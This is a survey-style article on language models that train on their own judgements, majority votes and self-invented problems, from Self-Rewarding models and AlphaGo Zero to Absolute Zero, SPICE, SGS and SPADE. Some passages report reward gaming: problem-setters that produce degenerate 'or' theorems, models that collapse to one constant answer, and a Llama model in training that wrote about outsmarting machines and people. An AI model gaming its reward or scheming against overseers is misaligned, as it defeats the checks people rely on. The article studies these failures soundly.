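At $\beta = 1$, the formula squares each probability, and the queen move's probability rises to 57%. Huang and colleagues prove that once the best answer has more than half the probability, choosing the most likely token at each step will find it. The compute-heavy search then happens only once, during training, and the finished model answers quickly.

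How much searching this takes depends on how often the base model already gives its best answer. If $y^*(x)$ is that answer, Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

and prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to it. If the best answer typically has a probability of one in a thousand, the coefficient is about 1,000. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can need far fewer samples, but only for models with a helpful mathematical structure.

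They drew 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. Compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, the results were mixed, though on every task at least one model improved. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on its selected answers raised its accuracy by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to choosing the most likely token at each step. These figures come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

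Selecting answers by probability failed when a model's confidence was only weakly related to correctness. It could also favour short answers that skipped the reasoning, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability. The theory guarantees only that the model will converge on the answer it already assigns the highest probability, so sharpening doesn't help unless that answer is good.

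### Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, was an early attempt to build a training loop from a model's own judgements. Its motivation, close to SPIN's, was that a reward learned from human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve with the model it trains. The researchers therefore used one model to write answers and judge them, so that training could change the judge too.

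"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each round after that, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO training. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons before this training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also got better at judging answers. They found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning and concluded that the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

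The training still relied on other models. A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts, and the researchers used Claude 2's comparisons of checkpoints to decide when to stop each round. The scoring instructions also awarded a point for answers written from an AI assistant's perspective, so part of the gain may reflect a style that GPT-4 also rated highly.

### Training on majority votes

When answers are short and easy to compare, a model can judge them by how often they agree. It answers each question many times and treats the most common final answer as correct, and training rewards every attempt that reached it. For a single question, this works like lowering the sampling temperature. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

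In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each problem. They trained the model on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions it had not trained on. At its peak, it scored about twice as high as before training. On two of the training sets, it matched a model trained with the true answers.

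The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

Rewarding a model for matching the consensus among its own answers encourages it to give the same answer to every problem. A model that solves every problem correctly on 70% of its attempts receives an average reward of 0.7, while a model that answers 0 to everything receives 1. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model partway through this change, when its reasoning steps were still correct but its final answer was "0", matching the consensus.

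Others have found the same rise and fall. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on agreement among the model's answers and rewards based on its confidence. Every method eventually failed, and when it failed depended more on the starting model than on the training details. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable under majority voting, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence.

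Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in several ways. Holding back 1% of DAPO with true answers was enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems kept the model improving for longer, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed. Taking the votes once from the original model, instead of repeatedly from the changing one, kept training stable and worked about as well.

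Accuracy did not collapse when the model was trained directly on a small test set either. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the votes soon became unanimous, so every attempt earned the same reward and learning stopped. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large supply of new problems keeps pushing the model towards agreement until it finds the shortcut.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training a model on majority votes can sometimes correct its most common answer to a question. This could not happen if a vote only strengthened the most common answer to each question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, which it did not train on. The most common answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about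 three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

One proposed explanation is that all questions share the same parameters. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. On this account, wrong votes do damage only if their errors push the parameters in a common direction.

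Random errors show how this works. Suppose each true reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability $\varepsilon$. Its expected value becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1 - r) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,r$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. The expected update is therefore $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the update from true rewards. With 30% of the rewards wrong, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

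Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that different rewards would produce from the same answers. They compared each update with the one from the true rewards, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. With 20% of rewards flipped at random, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error. When the same share was flipped according to length, so that the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest incorrect ones gained it, the cosine fell to 0.29. Rewards based on majority votes behaved like the randomly flipped ones on all five models tested.

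Training on true answers still worked better than training on majority votes. Before training, a majority vote over 64 attempts was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% for the model trained on votes and 84.5% for the model trained on true answers. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 24 points with votes and 26 with true answers. Training on votes taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently, but did less to make that answer correct.

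These runs ended long before Shafayat's model collapsed. They also used a Qwen model, and models from that family can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Still, the two studies are consistent, because early in training, wrong votes concern different problems and largely cancel out. When a model gives the same answer to everything, all problems share the error, so no batch is large enough to average it out. Misconceptions that recur across many questions would not average out either.

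The studies differ on where the votes should come from. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but produced much less of the useful update. Taking votes only once, at the start, may therefore make training more stable but reduce how much the model learns.

### A check that comes from running code

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on practice problems related to one hard programming problem, without having it judge its own answers to the hard problem. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes the practice problems, each with a program that solves it, and a second copy trains on them. Running each program produces the correct outputs, and the model rewrites the problem statement to match what the program does.

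The researchers tested this on recent contest problems that Qwen3-8B solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. Without any way to check answers to the target problem, the method raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. Majority voting did slightly better when the right solution was the most common one. When the right solution was only the second most common, voting did much worse, but the practice problems still helped.

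The method needs no verifier for the target problem, but it still relies on the Python interpreter for reliable information about every practice problem, which a vote cannot provide. The model's starting ability still mattered, since it gained almost nothing on problems it had solved in 10% of attempts or fewer.

### What happens without any judging

A model that repeatedly trains on its own unfiltered answers gets worse, because random drift from limited samples accumulates. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text.

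Suppose, for example, that a model gives one common answer with a probability of 50% and 50 rare answers with a probability of 1% each. Each generation draws 100 answers from the current model, and the next model reproduces their proportions exactly. A given rare answer has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of being missing from the first sample. Once an answer is missing from a sample, every later model gives it a probability of zero.

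| Generation | Expected number of rare answers remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 5 | about 14 |
| 10 | about 8 |

No step favours the common answer, and each answer's average share over many repetitions of the experiment stays the same. Variety still shrinks, because shares drift at random and an answer whose share reaches zero cannot return. If the process continues, only one answer remains. Majority voting also leads to collapse, but there the reward pushes the model towards a single answer.

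The example discards the old data in every generation, but developers can keep it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that adding synthetic data to the real data, instead of replacing it, avoids the problem. In the example, the original 100 answers would stay in the dataset, so none of them could vanish.

The random drift also stays bounded. When the dataset grows by 100 answers per generation, the batch added in generation $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the total, counting the original data as the first batch. If an answer's true share is $s$ and each batch has $n$ answers, the variance of its share in the dataset is at most

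$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \cdot \frac{s(1-s)}{n}$$

which is about 1.64 times the variance from the original sample alone, however many generations follow. If each batch replaces the last, the variance keeps growing until only one answer is left.

Keeping real data prevents decay but does not help the model surpass that data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifying synthetic data before training on it. Verification can both prevent decay and raise accuracy if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Verification alone does not protect variety, because a verifier that rejects unusual but correct answers removes them faster than chance would.

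## Can a model invent the problems it learns from?

A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, so a fixed set of human-written problems becomes less useful as the model improves. Since 2025, several research groups have had language models write their own practice problems and adjust the difficulty during training. The idea comes from board-game programs that play against themselves and so always face an opponent of their own strength.

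### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

Seven years before SPIN, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) made a similar argument in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They warned that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained on it, and they built AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human games.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a forecast $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network forecasts the winner from there. At every step along the way, the simulation picks the move with the highest value of

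$$Q(s,a) + c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average forecast so far after move $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N(s,a)$ counts the simulations that have tried it. The second term steers early simulations towards moves with high $P(s,a)$. It shrinks as $N(s,a)$ grows, so the results of looking ahead gradually outweigh the network's initial probabilities.

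The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the positions after it keep turning out well, and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations end up exploring it. Its probability after the search is 75%. Training then moves the network towards the search's probabilities by lowering the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c' \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

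where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is the SFT loss with the search's probabilities in place of the demonstrators'. An improved network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network a better target.

This procedure is a form of expert iteration. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) describe expert iteration as alternating between an expert that plans carefully at individual positions and an apprentice that learns to apply the improvements elsewhere.

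Reweighting cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero. AlphaGo Zero also avoids this problem by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so the search may try any legal move. A Go player never has more than 362 options, so random trials have a reasonable chance of finding something useful, but random strings of words are almost never useful.

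To compare this target with a human one, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert players' moves. They used the same loss, but set the target probability of the expert's move to 1 and gave less weight to predicting the winner. The second network correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in its test set, more than any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero's network was worse at predicting human moves, but the program beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training.

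After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had first trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master also used hand-designed features, so the second match does not isolate the effect of the human data.

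The larger AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. When Silver and colleagues switched off its search and played the network's most probable move, the rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the first published version of AlphaGo, which used search. Even after 40 days, the search was still far stronger than the network being trained to match it.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called the program "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but it depended on some unusual advantages of Go. The rules are exact, so a program can simulate any sequence of moves without error, and the final position always has a definite winner. The opponent improves at the same rate as the player, which keeps the games close. The only knowledge of Go the program needed from people was the rules, the scoring method, and the board's grid layout and symmetries.

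Most work that people want from a language model has no opponent or final score, so Molfetta and colleagues used games to produce training text. They trained search programs on board games, turned records of their searches into written reasoning, and fine-tuned language models on the text. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, and its win rate at games outside the training set rose from 15% to 45%. The gains varied between models, and because this was a base model, some of the improvement in mathematics may come from learning to set out an answer. The language model still learns from fixed text, but the text comes from a program that can become stronger than any human player.

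### Rewarding a problem for its difficulty

The more common approach replaces the opponent with a role called the proposer or challenger, which writes problems for a second role, the solver. The solver earns a reward for a right answer, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a simple rule:

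$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, instead rewarded problems that the solver gets right half the time. Each attempt counts as 1 or 0, so the variance of the results is $s(1-s)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at even odds. The proposer receives

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(s(1-s) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

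and a penalty of 0.1 if the question is invalid. The table applies both rules to a problem that the solver attempts eight times.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also aims for problems the solver has an even chance of solving, but it has no known answers to check attempts against. It bases the reward on the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer, and the reward is highest when that share is exactly half.

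The SPICE team tested all three rules in their own system, on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average test score was 44.9 with their rule, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. They argue that Absolute Zero's rule equates difficulty with value for learning, since it gives the highest reward for problems the solver almost always fails. Some of those problems will be flawed rather than hard, and the occasional success may be a lucky guess.

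### Where the right answers come from

A model that writes a problem also needs a reliable answer to it. Absolute Zero gets one by running code. Each of its tasks starts from a program, an input and the output the program produces. For example, the program might double a number and add 1, turning 3 into 7. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from examples such as 3 → 7 and 5 → 11. When the solver has to write the program, it sees half of the examples, and Python tests its program on all of them.

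The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output, so the proposer does not have to supply the answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The researchers supplied one seed program, which returns its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it.

Problems that a model invents for itself can rival human-curated ones as training data, but which does better depends on the starting model. Absolute Zero, which uses invented problems, raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The next best model that started from the Coder version scored 44.3. The best comparison model overall scored 48.6 after learning from 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems, but it started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, from which Absolute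 Zero reached only 46.8.

Most of the Coder model's improvement was in mathematics, where its average rose by 15.2 points although every practice task was about code. Larger Coder models also gained more, with the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter versions improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tests resembling the practice tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the larger two continued to improve.

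In Zhao and colleagues' system, training the proposer had surprisingly little effect and mattered less than keeping the problems varied. The average score fell by 1.4 points when they trained only the solver and didn't reward the model for proposing good problems. It fell by 3 points when the proposer's prompt no longer included past problems as examples to encourage variety.

R-Zero works with ordinary questions, which a code interpreter can't check. It trains two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver, and takes the solver's most common answer as the correct one. The R-Zero paper reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning.

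According to the SPICE paper, R-Zero's performance declined after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of its majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 63%. The reward rule probably contributed, because it favors questions on which only half of the solver's answers agree, and majority votes are least reliable on those questions. As the challenger gets better at finding them, more of the training labels are wrong.

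SPICE, developed mainly at Meta, takes its answers from documents. One model plays two roles. As the challenger, it reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. In the other role, it must answer that question without seeing the passage. The 20,000 documents cover mathematics and general subjects. The questions are either multiple-choice or have short answers that a rule can compare with the answer from the text.

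One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance to the Sun. Early in training, the challenger generated a question whose answer was just the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated a problem about an alien planet with a moon and star the same sizes as ours. The problem gave the moon's distance, and the solver had to find how far away the star must be for a perfect eclipse. The answer is still a figure in the passage, but finding it requires reasoning about angular size.

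The SPICE team ran the rival methods themselves and averaged the results over eleven tests. They also tried a fixed challenger, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, which was much larger than the models it taught.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed larger challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
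| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did better than the fixed challenger with all four models, so a weaker challenger that adapts can be more useful than a stronger one that doesn't. To see whether both the challenger and the solver improved, Liu and colleagues tested later versions of each against an early version of the other. The early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% against later challengers, and the success rate on the early challenger's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers.

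The documents also raised the score, which reached 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them in a comparison of training runs. Performance rose steadily through all 640 training steps, so the experiment does not show where SPICE would level off. Documents do not guarantee a correct label, because the model writes the question and picks out the answer, and it can misread the text.

### Why problem-setters degenerate

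Without outside material, the proposer and the solver have the same information, so any benefit has to come from extra computation, as it does when a model judges its own answers. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this benefit to problems that are much easier to create than to solve, such as factoring the product of two primes. Training on such problems can turn knowledge the model has in one form into a skill it lacks.

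Their account of what makes a problem useful comes from data compression. Let $X$ be the data that the loop produces. Among all the models $P$ that fit within a given size and amount of computation, take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of a description of the model, and the second is what remains unpredictable given that model. At the minimum, the first term measures the structure a learner could absorb from the data, and the second measures what looks like noise to that learner. A thousand copies of one easy problem score low on both. Random digits have no structure and a lot of noise. Good practice material has a lot of structure that the learner can absorb but hasn't yet.

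What counts as noise depends on the learner. A modest model may be able to factor a four-digit product but not a 300-digit one, whose factors might as well be random to a model that never finds them. So the difficulty of the problems has to track the solver's ability.

A reward based on success rates measures only one sign of a good problem, which is that the solver gets it right some of the time, whatever the reason. Under strong training pressure, a proposer can earn this reward with problems that are tangled, ambiguous, wrongly labelled or unrelated to the skills its developers want. An opponent in Go can't do the same, because any difficult game it creates is still a game of Go, which is what the solver is training to win.

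Training on self-generated problems can fail in several ways. Liu, Qi and colleagues report that Absolute Zero tends to propose trivial variants of its seed program, $f(x) = x$. In R-Zero, the labels deteriorate. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), Yu, Mou and colleagues followed two Qwen2.5-Math models that trained repeatedly on their own labels. Over three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds added little or lowered the scores. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes the same rise, plateau and decline as common in self-training loops. It proposes measuring how much usable information each round adds, in order to predict the decline before it appears in test scores.

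Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend updating the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity over time, and bringing in outside information. The plateau of Absolute Zero's smallest model is consistent with their point about capacity, and SPICE's results without documents support their point about outside information, but neither experiment was designed to test their theory.

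### Adding a judge of the problems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, addressed degenerate problems by adding a role that judges the problems. They tested this method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof, so the verifier is as dependable as the rules of Go.

The goal was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. Software had translated them into Lean from ordinary text, and the researchers had removed easy ones and those that other models had shown or judged to be unprovable. Three models began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had extensive training in Lean:

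- The Solver writes proofs.
- The Conjecturer sees a theorem that the Solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one.
- The Guide scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity. It does not change during training.

In each round, the Solver makes eight attempts at every target theorem and every new one, and Lean checks them. The Solver trains on its correct proofs, excluding proofs of theorems it proves more than half the time. The Conjecturer trains on the reward $R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$.

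The first factor is $1 - s$. It drops to zero if the Solver never succeeds, or if the new theorem is among the 30% with the highest success rates in the batch. The Guide's score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the total score 0.

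Suppose the Solver proves a new theorem once in eight tries, so $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 7/8. If the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, $R_{\text{guide}}$ is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is the product of the two, 5.25 out of a possible 7. An equally hard theorem with a complexity of 4 gets a reward of 0. A lemma with the top Guide score of 8 gets a reward of 4 if the Solver proves it half the time. The method then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.

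Bailey and colleagues ran the method for much longer than earlier studies had, generating more than 6 billion tokens. They measured the cumulative solve rate, the share of target theorems that the Solver had proved at least once by a given point in training. To estimate where it would end up, they fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the number of outputs generated so far, $R_0$ is the initial rate and $A$ is the eventual limit. The constants $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set the midpoint and steepness of the climb.

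The fitted limit for SGS was 67.1%. The paper reports this as 7% higher than the limit for ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains only on the target theorems. SGS passed that lower estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million outputs, and SGS proved almost a tenth of these within 8 million outputs. These results don't show whether the original model could have proved them with enough attempts.

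After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times as large, did with four attempts per theorem. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, and whose count includes any theorem it ever proved while training on that same set. The result shows what long practice on a particular set of problems can achieve, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at mathematics in general.

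Without the Guide, more than 80% of the Conjecturer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets'. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, so a long list can give the Solver an occasional success without teaching it much about the target. Judged by success rates, the Conjecturer was producing far more problems that the Solver could learn from, but the extra problems did not improve the solve rate on the targets.

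With the Guide, the new theorems stayed similar to the targets in length and form. In one example about the sides of a triangle, the Conjecturer wrote a version that assumed an ordering of the side lengths, a natural first case in proving the full theorem.

The Guide had a smaller effect on the final score. Without it, the fitted limit was 65.5%, only 1.6 points lower, and repeated fits of the curve varied by about 1.1 points. SGS stayed ahead of the version without the Guide at every stage of training, which makes the difference more convincing, but the Guide accounts for less than half of the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. Showing the Conjecturer unsolved theorems contributed more. When the researchers removed both, the Conjecturer still wrote difficult problems, but the Solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone.

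Leaving the Conjecturer untrained also prevented its decline, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the Conjecturer could write. This version did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than SGS without the Guide.

The Solver can also cause a breakdown. Under one popular training method, its answers quickly became almost identical across attempts, so it solved nearly every problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer earns no reward for either kind of problem, and the invented problems added almost nothing to the final solve rate.

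Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to fall short on the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to recognise problems that soon lead to a proof of the target. This would reward problems for how much they help the Solver learn, which a success rate only approximates.

### From single problems to whole environments

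*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond questions with a single answer by having a model write complete training environments as Python programs. Each program tracks a situation, responds to the model's actions over many turns and assigns the reward. A simple example is a word-guessing game that marks which letters of each guess are correct.

The model also writes a hint for every environment it designs. Its reward as the designer is its average score as a player with the hint minus its average score without it. If the player succeeds 70% of the time with the hint and 20% without, the designer's reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or easy, because the player doesn't need it. This screens out many, but not all, of the bad problems that a success rate would reward. In a game of purely guessing a secret number, a hint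 that reveals the number would also produce a high reward, even though there would be nothing to learn.

SPADE's largest model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 5.3 points higher across eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning than the best method with a fixed set of environments. Training also raised scores on two tests of using software tools over several turns, by 5.7 and 13.9 points. In the games setting, the advantage over fixed environments grew with model size. The approach therefore works on models well above the 3 to 8 billion parameters in the SPICE tests, and on tasks that take many steps.

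SPADE still relies on outside material. The researchers found that it needed documents from a large pretraining corpus as inspiration for new environments, along with a memory of the environments it had already written. It also gives the model control over the scoring, since the reward is part of the program, and running the program in Python doesn't check whether the scoring rule is well designed.

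### What people still supply

None of these systems trains the solver to reproduce human answers to its practice problems, so none has the fixed human target that the SPIN argument assumes. People still contribute to these systems in other ways.

| System | Starting point | Source of the problems | Check on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random network | Games against itself | Rules of Go |
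| Absolute Zero | Pretrained model | The model and one seed program | Python |
| R-Zero | Pretrained model | The model | Majority vote |
| SPICE | Pretrained model | The model and 20,000 documents | Answers from the documents |
| SGS | Model trained to prove theorems | The model and 3,323 target theorems | Lean |
| SPADE | Pretrained model | The model, documents and earlier environments | Scoring code by the model, run in Python |

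People also write the prompts, which can carry a good deal of judgement. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions during a long trial run. They read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems that had them. The Guide gives long "or" statements low scores because of those instructions. Zhao and colleagues chose Absolute Zero's three types of task and banned certain software packages. After a Llama model in training wrote about outsmarting both machines and people, they also called for human oversight of systems like Absolute Zero.

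Human-written examples can also widen the range of problems. Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each produced. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. Prompts that drew on a whole set of 175 human-written instructions raised the figure to 29, more than the 20 kinds in the set. Expanding on single examples gave less variety, so the benefit depends on how developers use the examples.

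The largest human contribution to these methods is the pretraining text. The "zero" in Absolute Zero and R-Zero means that fine-tuning uses no human data, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. The quality of the pretrained model also affects how much it can gain from its own problems. Absolute Zero added 13.2 points to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model but only 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B. A comparable method that used human-curated problems added 4.5 points to the same Llama model.

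## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

A model's pretraining may also limit what later training can achieve. If reinforcement learning (RL) only changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce, then the pretrained model, rather than the demonstrations, sets the ceiling. Further RL would make the model more reliable, but new abilities would have to come from better pretraining.

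The reward-tilted distribution cannot raise a probability of zero, but in principle this hardly restricts a language model. The last step of the model's calculation gives every token a positive probability, so it could write any text. In practice, the model is limited by the number of attempts it can feasibly make.

Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for the set of answers a model can in practice produce within a finite budget. Capability elicitation makes answers already in this set more frequent, while capability creation adds new answers to it. A higher test score could come from either, since a model that rarely gave a right answer also scores higher by giving it more often.

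### Comparing models over many attempts

If RL creates abilities, a trained model should solve problems that the model it started from cannot solve even with hundreds of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. The six tests ranged from school problems to the 2024 AIME. Both versions of each model had the same sampling settings and the same prompt, without worked examples.

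The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The same reversal occurred in programming and in mathematics problems with images, where the baseline models had already had some fine-tuning.

For example, suppose a base model solves each problem in a set on 2% of its attempts. After RL, it always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. The base model's pass@k is $1 - 0.98^k$.

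| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 90% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 90% |
| 114 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 90% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 114 attempts. Most users would still prefer the trained model, which is 45 times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve a tenth of the problems, no matter how many attempts it gets.

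In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, accuracy on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On the 2024 AIME, nearly every problem that a trained model solved was also one that its base model could solve. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's did not close the gap, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

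On new problems of the same kind, the base model's pass@256 was also 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points higher than what six RL algorithms achieved in one attempt. Even if RL can only elicit abilities the base model already has, these methods left much of that ability unused.

### Lucky guesses

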